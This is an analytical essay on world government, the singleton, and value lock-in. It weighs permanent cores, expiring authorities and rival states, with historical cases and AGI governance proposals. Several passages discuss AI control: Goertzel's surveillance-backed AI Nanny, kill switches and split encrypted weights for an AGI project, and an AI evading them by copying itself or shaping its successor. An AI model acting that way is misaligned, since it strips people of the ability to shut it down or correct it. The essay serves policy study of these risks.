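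The second rule is close to Popper's definition of democracy, and the third rules out the choice that leads to his paradox. Some real constitutions take a similar approach, with clauses that forbid their own amendment.

In easy cases the core works well. Voters can repeal any tax, dismiss any government, and adopt any new charter that contains the three rules. If 70% of them want to make a popular president ruler for life, they can keep re-electing her, but they cannot abolish elections.

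Dissolution, the fifth test change, is harder. If the federation splits into fifty independent states, each government gets power that the rest of the world can't easily take back, although its own citizens might. The core could permit this if every new state starts with the same three rules, but nobody would then enforce them, and a few of the states might become tyrannies. Defenders who forbid dissolution for that reason have moved to the guarantee reading of permanence, while those who permit it let citizens use the core to end its protection.

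Space settlement poses another problem. MacAskill points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to get them could keep them indefinitely. Any decision about who gets which star might then break the third rule, so the federation would have to forbid settlement or send its own enforcers with every ship. The rule would thus restrict one of the largest projects people might ever want to undertake, even though it seemed to concern only political procedure.

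Enforcement requires more than the text suggests. To stay dominant, an institution of the kind described in *AGI and Lock-in* would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing army, and from leaving to found a rival civilization, which might take extensive surveillance. Answering a similar worry, Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would micromanage people or try to expand its own powers, as large human bureaucracies tend to do. He was right that these habits aren't part of the definition, but an agency with a few narrow duties may still need very broad powers to carry them out.

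The enforcer also seems to break the third rule. If later citizens can't dismiss it, the founders have given it power that nobody can take back. But if they can, a majority can remove it and then install a tyrant. Defenders could answer that the rule concerns only what republicans call uncontrolled power, and that a machine has no such power if it can only block violations of three rules. This is a fair answer when the violations are obvious, but when they aren't, the machine or somebody else has to choose how to interpret the rules.

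### Who interprets the core

Finnveden and his colleagues propose storing an institution's goal as one or more minds, either AI systems or digital copies of the founders' brains. When a hard case arises, the institution starts a fresh copy, explains the situation and asks for a judgment. The copy hasn't spent centuries in office, so power and habit haven't changed its views. MacAskill compares a similar scheme to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them, instead of the Supreme Court, what the United States Constitution means.

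Suppose a rich man makes 12 billion digital copies of himself in a world of 10 billion people. If each copy has a vote, he wins every election, and the second rule no longer protects anyone else. If the copies have no vote, most people in the world can't take part in removing their rulers. The founders might never have considered the question. A stored founder could still answer it, but that would be a new political decision by someone who had never held office under the living and whom they could not dismiss.

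Defenders could instead propose that citizens elect judges for limited terms, and that the stored founders serve only as witnesses to what the words originally meant. This seems better, because living citizens would then decide new questions. But it makes the core less permanent, because a majority that elected enough judges could change the meaning of "power that later citizens couldn't take back" without altering the text.

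The meaning of the three rules can also expand. MacAskill mentions that the whole world might first commit only to some minimal moral norms, and that these might lead inexorably to a more thorough lock-in. For example, judges could decide that a religion gives its priests irreversible power if it forbids members to leave, and later that a school also gives them such power if it teaches children never to question the religion. Each ruling might be reasonable, but after enough of them the rules would control much of private life.

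### Whose values are in the core

Even without such expansion, not everyone would accept the rules. Some believers think a society should punish blasphemy, and some anarchists reject all rulers, removable or not. Schliesser complains that MacAskill has no theory that accounts for such deep disagreement. He argues that real moral pluralism includes tolerating close-minded and morally cautious views. He also argues that a movement that plans humanity's future without anyone's authority or consent will make many people indignant. His complaint is about a social movement, but it applies even more strongly to founders who would impose their plan permanently and by force.

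The usual defense is that people with close-minded views may live by them inside the framework, as long as they don't impose them on the world. A strict religious community could forbid its members to criticize its doctrine and expel those who did. But it would have to let members leave, and some would regard this freedom as a threat to their children's souls, so the core is not neutral. Defenders do better to admit this and argue that people who disagree about almost everything still have a common reason to want their rulers removable, since any of them might end up under rulers they hate. That argument is less persuasive to someone who is sure of winning power and of being right.

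A population might also accept the core only because its members were designed to. MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced technology could have people designed to endorse the regime, and that well-meaning people could entrench the moral views of their time by choosing their descendants' preferences. Such a society could keep all three rules indefinitely, as could Ord's dystopia that its own inhabitants want. A core meant to protect correction would probably need a fourth rule against designing future citizens to agree with present ones. That rule would be harder to write than the others because parents already shape what their children believe.

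### If the core is wrong

The founders may also make mistakes about the core. Protecting free criticism might turn out to mean allowing people to publish instructions that let any angry person kill millions. Regular elections might produce worse government than some method nobody has thought of yet. Defenders reply that a short core contains fewer errors than a long one and leaves people free to discover and discuss the errors it does contain. But discovering an error doesn't help much if nobody may change the core.

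Founders could allow amendments to the core by a very demanding procedure, such as three four-fifths votes held twenty years apart. Let p be the chance that the core contains a serious error that citizens would fix by this procedure, and q the chance that they would use it to destroy a good core. If leaving the error in place and destroying a good core would both be permanent and about equally bad, founders should allow amendments when p is greater than q. If p is 5% and q is 2%, a completely fixed core is the greater risk. Nobody knows the real figures, and q may rise over time as citizens have more opportunities to make the mistake. Still, founders who insist on a completely fixed core must be very confident in their own work, and they wanted changeable contents because they lacked that confidence.

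They also don't have to decide everything at the start. Finnveden and his colleagues note that an institution could first secure itself for a few decades, then slowly increase its stability as people reflect and become more confident about their values. MacAskill describes almost the same process as a danger. Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then another forty, until no one can remove them. A careful founding generation and an ambitious dictator could follow the same schedule, and would differ in whether anyone outside the government could refuse an extension.

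## The case for a world authority that expires

If an authority has an end date, the people who want to keep it have to win approval again, and everyone else can end it by refusing. Supporters accept that the world might need a singleton, or something close to one, to get through a dangerous period, but they don't expect its founders to know what should come afterward. An authority that expires fits the ability reading of permanence but not the guarantee reading.

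### Jefferson's 19 years

In a letter to James Madison dated September 6, 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but don't own it. He argued that if a man could pledge his land for debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. A society has only the rights of its members added together, he reasoned, so it can't leave its debts to later generations either.

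To find out how long a debt could last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he needed a term that would be the same in any year. He let it run from the date of the debt until most of the people who were adults on that date had died.

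The French naturalist Buffon had published a table of the ages at which 23,994 people died. Jefferson imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

In symbols, let N(x) be the number of people older than x. Because this population never changes, the adults who survive T years after a debt are exactly as numerous as the people who are now older than 21 + T. Jefferson's term is therefore the T for which

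N(21 + T) = ½ × N(21).

This makes T the median age of adults minus 21, and the median adult in Buffon's population was not quite 40. The term grows as people live longer, and would be 30 years if everyone lived to 81 and adult ages were evenly spread. If the founders of a world order never died, their laws would never lapse. Using Jefferson's idea against Caplan's immortal dictators therefore requires choosing a fixed date and giving up Jefferson's reason for choosing it.

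Jefferson extended the 19-year limit from debts to every law and constitution. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right." He also considered the reply that people who can repeal a law are as free as people whose laws expire. Paine would write something close to this about unrepealed laws two years later. Jefferson thought repeal was much harder than it sounds, because the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them.

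Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 60 votes to pass anything. If 45 members support a law, its 55 opponents can't repeal it. But if the law expires unless the legislature renews it, the 45 supporters are too few to keep it.

### Madison's reply

On February 4, 1790, Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that the idea was a great one but didn't altogether fit "the course of human affairs". He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature can't take back, and ordinary laws, because his objections to the idea were different for each.

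A constitution that people revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each approaching deadline might create new factions. And if society had to act to renew its government by a fixed date, an accident or a quarrel could leave the country without one.

On debts, Madison accepted that the earth belongs to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead also left improvements, and people who benefit from them owe something in return. A country may borrow to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations, and 19 years might be too short to repay the money. Madison wanted each generation to leave its successors debts no greater than the benefits it gave them. A world authority that borrowed for 60 years to build a defense against asteroids could meet this standard while breaking Jefferson's 19-year limit.

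Madison used Jefferson's own argument against letting ordinary laws expire. If factions and procedure can stop a legislature from repealing a bad law, they can also stop it from renewing a good one. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so those rights might end at the deadline, and people would fight over whether to restore them. Even if the legislature always renewed the laws in time, property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would have less reason to work for distant rewards.

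Jefferson and Madison were both right about legislatures, but neither expiry nor continuation is a safe default in general. Expiry is better when the worst likely outcome is a bad rule that nobody can remove, and continuation is better when it is a period with no rule in force. A singleton may make both outcomes worse than anything Jefferson and Madison had in mind.

Madison also defended tacit consent, by which people accept a law if they don't object to it. He argued that without it, a majority could not bind anyone who came of age after the founding, and society would have to reenact every law unanimously whenever it gained new members. His argument exposes a gap in Jefferson's scheme, under which a person who turns 21 a year after a law passes must obey it for 18 years without having agreed to it. But as Paine saw, silence counts as consent only if people could have refused.

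Madison still thought the principle useful in particular cases, as a curb on unjust burdens. He had little hope that Congress would adopt it.

### Temporary commitments for advanced AI

MacAskill revived Jefferson's proposal in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorize them after, say, 20 years, because AGI could make it possible to enforce commitments indefinitely. He finds such reauthorization clauses especially attractive where nobody yet knows what a wise decision looks like, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space.

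He also suggests measuring the period by the amount of computation done instead of by the calendar. If machines do most of a society's thinking, 20 years might bring more intellectual change than the previous thousand. Suppose a law lapses once the world has done 20 times as much computation as in the law's first year. If computation doubles every year, the running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, so the law lapses during its fifth year.

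Human voters might not be ready when the computation limit is reached, since their thinking won't have sped up. The owners of the computers could also postpone the vote by leaving machines idle or concealing how much they use them. Holding the vote on a fixed date or when the limit is reached, whichever comes first, would prevent indefinite delay, though it wouldn't give voters more time.

In January 2026, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar applied the idea to a possible singleton in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. They argue that the first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the system follows, and that the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the system then improved fast enough, the board might be able to disarm every other military and take control of most of the economy. That would make the project a world government, even though nobody had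 designed it as one.

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that this possibility makes it more desirable to govern the project under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would probably do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. They hold this view weakly and don't claim that it outweighs other considerations. They also acknowledge that the project itself would choose whether to give power back to others. A deadline for renegotiation doesn't obviously change that.

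Under MacAskill's draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the members would make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Amending the treaty would take two thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52%, so it could block the definitive arrangements alone if they counted as an amendment. The draft has no provision for what would happen if the members missed the deadline.

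### Ending on a date or on a condition

Founders can also make an authority's end depend on an event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without risks such as human extinction. The halt would last as long as that takes, whether three years or a century.

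The "long reflection", which Ord and MacAskill have both developed, would also end when a condition was met. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines that humanity first reduces existential risk to a low and stable level, then takes its time to work out what kind of future it wants. People would need enough confidence in the general direction before taking any step they couldn't reverse, but they could move on without answering every moral question. MacAskill describes a similarly stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a flourishing society would be.

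The long reflection doesn't strictly require a singleton, but someone would have to stop an impatient minority from settling distant stars before the debate was over, and might need a great deal of power to do it. Whoever held that power might then have to judge whether humanity had reflected enough. If they wanted to stay in power, they could always raise another question and extend the reflection by decades.

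In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny" designed to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission. Its designers would make the handover one of its basic goals and give it a strong inhibition against altering those goals. Goertzel thought the idea deserved serious discussion, but he did not firmly recommend it.

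At the end of the 200 years, the Nanny would leave office, but the world would still have a single ruler. Of the five test changes, Goertzel's deadline covers replacing the officeholder and perhaps the charter, but not abolishing the single authority, so it would not help people who came to regret having any such ruler.

A date is easier to check than a condition, but it can arrive when nobody is ready. MacAskill's draft treaty uses both, since the interim period ends five years after AGI or in 2045. A committee of experts could decide whether the project had reached AGI. If the committee were slow to admit it, the project's members would still have to make new arrangements in 2045.

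### Intelsat

MacAskill's model for this is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a quick success in its competition with the Soviet Union, and its allies wanted more influence than they could get in 1964. Both sides signed an interim agreement that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and promised to negotiate a definitive one later. The allies expected their bargaining position to improve as their technology caught up. The Americans expected this too, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

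The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains no expiry date. A committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, and the governments were to aim for new arrangements by January 1, 1970. But under Article XV, the interim agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it.

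Negotiations over Intelsat's definitive agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. They capped the American share of the vote at 40%. COMSAT, an American company, also lost management of the satellites after a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat's members privatized it in 2001.

So the strongest member did give up its dominance, without any gap in service. But the United States had never been able to run a global system alone, because it needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and any of them could leave the interim agreement on three months' notice. An AGI project that was turning into a singleton would need its partners less each year. Forethought's history of Intelsat makes a milder point, that if American dominance in AI grows over time, the United States may be less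 willing to trade later influence for early control.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Italy and some other non-nuclear states had resisted a treaty of unlimited duration, so the negotiators agreed that after 25 years the parties would hold a conference to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not list ending it as an option.

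At the 1995 conference in New York, Indonesia and several other non-aligned states wanted a series of 25-year terms, which would have given them regular occasions to ask what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. The United States and its allies pressed for an indefinite extension, which the conference adopted without a vote on May 11, recording that a majority supported it. In return, the other states got a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

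Later review conferences had no power to let the treaty lapse, and those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a substantive final document. It's hard to know whether fixed terms would have brought more disarmament, because the nuclear powers had other reasons to keep their weapons. But the parties made the treaty permanent at their one scheduled chance to keep it temporary. Individual states may still withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

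### The review of the UN Charter

When 50 countries negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, many of the smaller ones objected to giving five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. The Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion* lists Australia, Poland and most Latin American countries among those that regarded the veto as temporary, to be tested for ten years. *Keeping the promise to the world*, a 2026 opinion article by Haner in favor of a review, quotes the American delegate John Foster Dulles acknowledging that other states accepted the Charter only because it assured them of a chance to review it.

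That chance is Article 109, which provides for a conference of all members to review the Charter. If no conference had taken place by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the question of calling one had to go on that session's agenda. This is a weaker commitment than the one Haner describes, a broken promise to hold the conference within ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", but it has never set a date.

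No permanent member can veto the calling of a review conference. As WFM-IGP's *Reviving Article 109* explains, calling one takes the votes of two thirds of the Assembly, now 129 of 193 members, and any nine of the 15 members of the Security Council. But any permanent member can block the results. Under Article 108, an amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, have ratified it, and the same condition applies to changes that a review conference recommends. Members have used Article 108 to enlarge the Security Council, so it doesn't prevent all reform, but it lets each permanent member keep its veto for as long as it likes.

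Interest in a Charter review conference grew in 2025 and 2026. Haner reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the use of Article 109 in September 2025, and that Romania called for it in the General Assembly around June 2026. Ponzio argued in a policy brief, *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, that better-designed negotiations could open a realistic path to a conference. In *Reviewing the UN Charter*, written in November, Ryan (2026) thought the prospects for amendments were bleak. He still saw value in a conference where the wider membership could formally state the changes it wants and put the permanent members under public pressure.

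Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, has published a proposal to bypass the veto. A critical mass of states would ratify a new charter, and the new organization would take over the old one's assets and agreements, much as the United Nations succeeded the League of Nations. States can do this because the United Nations, unlike a singleton, can't stop them from founding another organization.

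In each of these cases, the important question is what happens if the deadline passes without agreement:

| Arrangement | If there is no agreement | Who can afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson's 19-year law | The law lapses | Its opponents |
| Intelsat's interim agreement | It continues until members replace it | The United States, for a few years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 | Unclear, since the clause listed only extensions | Nobody could be sure |
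| UN Charter | It continues | The permanent members |
| MacAskill's draft AGI treaty | Not stated | Probably whoever controls the AGI |

### Protections that must not lapse

Some protections may be useless if they fail even once. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. As an example, he imagined that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, in which case a few people among billions would have used one.

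Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, states can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if it harmed them too. Bostrom did not claim the hypothesis is true. But if it is, the protection has to last as long as people know how to make the dangerous technology, and Madison's interregnum could be fatal. If every renewal has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten fails is almost 10%.

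Founders could reduce this danger by separating the protection from the people who run it. The ban on making such bombs, and the inspections needed to enforce it, would continue by default. The director's appointment, the budget for anything beyond inspections, and any emergency powers would expire. If a renewal vote failed, the agency would be weaker but could still enforce the ban.

Under this design, part of the authority becomes permanent, so the founders would again have a small core and face all the disputes about interpreting and enforcing it. The agency's leaders would also have a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as inspection.

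A handover period would make less of the authority permanent. If the new agency has to be working before the old one closes, as happened with the management of Intelsat's satellites, the protection never stops. But during the handover two organizations have access to the most dangerous powers in the world, and they might disagree about which is in charge. A handover also requires a successor. If the negotiations over one fail, the founders must still choose between letting the old agency continue and accepting a gap in protection.

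### An authority that renews itself

The opposite worry is that the authority will not step down when its term ends. A singleton can defeat anyone who tries to enforce its end date, so Jefferson's complaint that it was ruling by force and not by right would be correct but have no effect. A public deadline does help in ordinary countries, because everyone knows at the same moment that the rulers have overstayed, but even there rulers often find ways around term limits.

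Goertzel proposes giving the ruling machine the goal of ending its own rule. A machine with the goal of handing over power by year 200 would do so even if nobody could force it to. This resembles the machine that exists only as long as voters allow, except that a date replaces the vote. To keep the machine from abandoning this goal, its designers must also keep it from reconsidering its goals in general, so a mistake in them would last for up to 200 years. The machine might also follow its instructions but keep most of its influence by choosing or designing a successor that continued its policies.

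MacAskill's draft relies more on physical control. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide the parts among the founding members, so that two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centers after the project develops AGI. They could also help enforce a deadline, since the leaders might shut down the data centers if the board stayed in office past it.

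How well this works depends on how many members must agree to use the switch. Suppose the nine members decide independently, and each has a 1% chance in any year of choosing to use it recklessly and, if the board overstays, a 50% chance of choosing to use it as intended.

| Members needed to shut the project down | Chance of a reckless shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a board that overstays |
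|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Any five of nine | About 1 in 80 million | 50% |

If the project is also protecting the world from a black ball, a reckless shutdown might be as bad as a board that never leaves. A switch that any one member can use helps stop the board from renewing its own power, but it does little to prevent lapses in protection. Requiring five members to agree reverses this. Requiring an intermediate number works better on these assumptions, but governments don't decide independently. They read the same intelligence reports, and a board could offer all of them a share of its power.

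In the EA Forum version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a calculation they call very simplified, which assumes that leaders' intentions are independent. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic, and four would have to cooperate, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Independence may be a reasonable first guess for coups, but it is less convincing for extensions, because leaders who would never support a dictator might all prefer another ten years of shared control to an uncertain renegotiation.

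Keys and switches also stop working if the AI can copy itself to computers that the members don't control, or if the board uses its early advantage to build new data centers without switches. The members would have to inspect for both throughout the interim period, while the project got steadily better at hiding them.

Even if everything worked, the switches would give the founding members power over the board without giving anyone power over those members. If the nine governments together can defeat every threat, they are the singleton. They could agree to extend their authority each time it was due to expire. People in the other countries could refuse their consent, as Jefferson wanted, but they could enforce the refusal only if they had kept some power that the nine could not take away.

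## The case that correction needs independent rivals

Other states can help people correct a bad government. They may outcompete it, invade it, take in its refugees, or show its citizens a better alternative. A singleton has no other states to play this role. Some people therefore think the world should stay divided among several powers, even if a singleton's founders would mean well and write it a good charter.

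### How other states correct a failing one

Bostrom listed five processes that can limit the damage when one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system: competition, intervention, emigration, imported technology and foreign example. Suppose a government forces its farmers onto communes and harvests fall by a third. Its neighbors' economies keep growing, and in a few decades they can outspend it on weapons and outbid it for allies. One of them might invade, or arm the government's opponents. Some farmers might emigrate, which helps them immediately and deprives the government of workers and taxes. Better seeds from abroad might make up part of the loss. And people who hear that farmers across the border eat well can cite them when calling for reform or revolution.

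Bostrom wrote that these mechanisms would not operate in a bad singleton. For competition and intervention, this follows almost directly from his definition, because an order that outsiders could overtake or invade would not be a singleton. The other three would fail because there would be nowhere outside its territory to flee to, and nobody beyond its control to invent things or live differently.

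Competition and intervention can force change on unwilling rulers. Imported technology and foreign examples give people tools and information, but rulers may be able to keep these out. Emigration lets people escape a policy without changing it, though a government that loses enough people may reconsider. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that the victims of a world state could not "vote with their feet". One voter among five billion has almost no influence on who governs, while anyone who moves abroad gets a different government. Cato holds that one can support globalization and still oppose global government, so its argument isn't a nationalist one.

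### Kant on universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant made an older version of the case in 1795, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his essay on how states might end war. He admitted that independent neighboring states are in a state of war unless a federation keeps them from fighting, but he still preferred this arrangement to merging them under one superior power. He argued that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", so he expected a universal monarchy to become a soulless despotism, stifle the seeds of good, and then fall into anarchy.

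Kant thought differences of language and religion kept peoples from merging. These differences also gave them pretexts for war, but he expected that as civilization progressed, they would agree on a peace that rested on a balance between competing powers. He wrote that despotism, the burial ground of freedom, also brings peace, but by weakening everyone.

If Kant was right, a universal monarchy would be hard to correct but would not be permanent. He expected it to collapse into anarchy because he thought law weakens as territory grows. That was plausible when a governor overseas might wait months for instructions, but it is less plausible now that orders arrive in a second. If machines enforced the law everywhere, it might no longer be true, and the despotism could continue without collapsing.

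### Foreign examples and succession

Bryan Caplan's "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains how foreign examples can bring down a regime. Totalitarian governments try to remake human behavior through an all-embracing ideology, a single party and police terror. Caplan argued that the main ones didn't last long because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their policies had become unsustainable. He noted that Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

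He thought the new leaders had lost faith largely because richer and happier countries existed, and senior officials were especially likely to see those countries for themselves. A totalitarian regime can prevent such demoralizing comparisons by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbors can remove it at little risk.

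A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its officials would have no direct evidence of a better way to live, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought stagnation might make it more stable, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule for officials to follow than one against only the changes that threaten the regime.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become once no free countries were left.

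He put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years and lasts at least a thousand more at 5%. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. He called these estimates guesswork, but together they imply at most a 20% chance that the number of countries drops to one. He believed that losing all rivals makes lasting tyranny far more likely, but he didn't think it makes correction impossible, since he gave a single world government a 75% chance of avoiding such tyranny.

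Succession may also matter less than he supposed. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But those dictators would still have faced coups and foreign enemies, which a singleton can defeat.

### Evidence from isolated and competing states

The Soviet Union fits Caplan's account fairly well. *How the Soviet elite lost faith in socialism in the 1980s* (Popov, 2018) quotes Lenin's 1919 claim that labor productivity would decide whether the new system won, and that socialism would defeat capitalism by surpassing it. Soviet officials could check this claim only because capitalist countries existed.

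Other explanations give more weight to slowing growth and to the party's loss of popular support. Caplan warned that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so connected that they effectively count as one observation. Foreign prosperity changed the minds of some officeholders, but it didn't give Soviet citizens the power to overrule the party. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms then snowballed, which Caplan thought the party's leaders could have prevented by considering only hard-liners for his job. Rivals made the regime more likely to correct itself, but the result still depended on whom it chose as leader.

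Nazi Germany is a clearer case of correction by outsiders. Caplan thought Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator and could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Other countries removed him, but only through a world war he had started by attacking them. A tyrant who left his neighbors alone might have had little to fear from them.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country largely closed to foreigners, shows how isolation can let a mistake go uncorrected. *AGI and Lock-in*, relying on the writer Jared Diamond, reports that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but that its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. This account is probably too simple, because lords kept stocks of guns and villagers used them against wild animals. The shoguns also reformed their finances several times during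 the isolation, so a government without close rivals can still change its policies. And giving up guns was a mistake mainly because foreigners still had them, so Japan would have had nothing to correct if the whole world had given them up.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that modern economic growth began in Europe because no empire reunited the continent after Rome fell, so its states had to compete, while China kept returning to imperial rule. Kenneth Pomeranz had given a rival explanation in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He found that the richest parts of China and England had similar levels of economic development until the late eighteenth century, and credited much of England's later lead to coal and to resources from the Americas. If he is right, political division explains less, though rivalry between European states was one reason they had colonies.

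All of these governments, including the isolated ones, shared the planet with others. No state has ever existed without outsiders, so nobody can compare how well states correct themselves with and without them.

### Central power as a cause of lock-in

Some protections against lock-in might make it more likely. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill favored the long reflection and international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objected that a central power able to limit competition in this way could also fix the world's values. He accepted that competition might make values converge too, as the ones that spread best displaced the rest. But he guessed that they would converge much faster under a central regulator. He gave no model or estimate of how much faster.

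Hanson also doubted that a central power would stay faithful to its founders' values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change, and software never dies but "consistently rots". A younger competitor usually replaces a decayed firm, but nothing could replace a decayed world government until it was too weak to prevent challengers, and by then it might be too weak to keep order. This is close to the anarchy Kant expected. Caplan instead feared a stagnant world state that never collapses. The two outcomes differ in how long a bad world government lasts, but in both, nobody corrects it while it is still strong.

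Schliesser used Chinese history to argue for keeping power divided. MacAskill had compared the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed in ancient China. Schliesser pointed out that historians also call this era the Warring States period, and that Renaissance Italy was similarly inventive and violent. He concluded that the absence of empire helps many values survive together. But he mentioned other possible sources of this variety, such as a complex division of labor or the freedom of democratic societies, and a singleton could have either.

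The Warring States period ended in 221 BCE, when Qin conquered the other states and founded an empire. States that can compete freely can conquer one another, so keeping several powers alive requires a way to stop the strongest from absorbing the rest.

### Variety inside a singleton

Defenders of a singleton can answer that variety doesn't require separate sovereign states. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies to reduce the danger of stagnation. The world federation could have 200 regions with their own taxes, schools and medical rules, and let anyone move between them. If one region banned a useful vaccine, its people could see the vaccine's results in other regions and leave.

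This would reproduce most of Bostrom's five processes, but only against a bad region:

| Process | If a region goes bad | If the world authority goes bad |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Workers and firms prefer other regions | No region can overtake it |
| Intervention | The world authority can step in | Nobody can step in |
| Emigration | People can move to another region | Its rules apply wherever they go |
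| Imported technology | Other regions can supply it | They can supply only what it permits |
| Foreign example | People can see better regions | Nobody can see life without the authority |

A successful region also puts less pressure on the center than a successful foreign country does. If a country's economy grows by 2% a year and its rival's by 4%, the rival roughly doubles in relative size in 35 years, and it can spend the extra income on weapons. If a region grows by 4% a year, the federation collects more tax. It can copy, ignore or abolish the region's policies without risking its survival. The totalitarian rulers Caplan describes allowed some contact with foreigners because they would otherwise have fallen behind. A singleton has no rivals to fall behind, so it lacks that reason to tolerate a region that embarrasses it.

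Regional variety that a central government permits protects mainly against honest mistakes. Officials who want good schools can learn a lot by comparing 200 school systems. If officials mostly want to stay in power, though, they can use the same comparisons to decide which regions to watch. Variety might still affect who comes to power next. If future leaders grow up under different systems, some will probably doubt the central government's doctrine, as some Soviet officials came to doubt theirs. A careful tyrant would recruit only from loyal regions, but a complacent government might not notice the danger until a doubter was in charge.

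Founders could also make the permission harder to withdraw. Each region could have its own police and collect the taxes that pay for the center, and the regions could jointly command the federation's forces. Kant thought something like this could work inside a state, arguing that even a race of intelligent devils could arrange a constitution under which their selfish inclinations held each other in check.

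Such a federation could still be a singleton. If any 150 of the 200 regions could together defeat every threat, the regions acting together would be the agency at the top, and the central officials would hold power by the regions' permission. The officials would then have rivals they couldn't abolish, even with no foreign states. But if 150 regions agreed to exploit the other 50, those 50 would have nobody outside to turn to.

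### What it costs to keep rivals

Keeping the world divided leaves in place the coordination problems a singleton could solve. Bostrom noted that arms races are expensive even without a war, and a war with future weapons might leave no civilization to correct. Caplan accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. He added that people have often overestimated such dangers, and that moderation and inaction are underrated.

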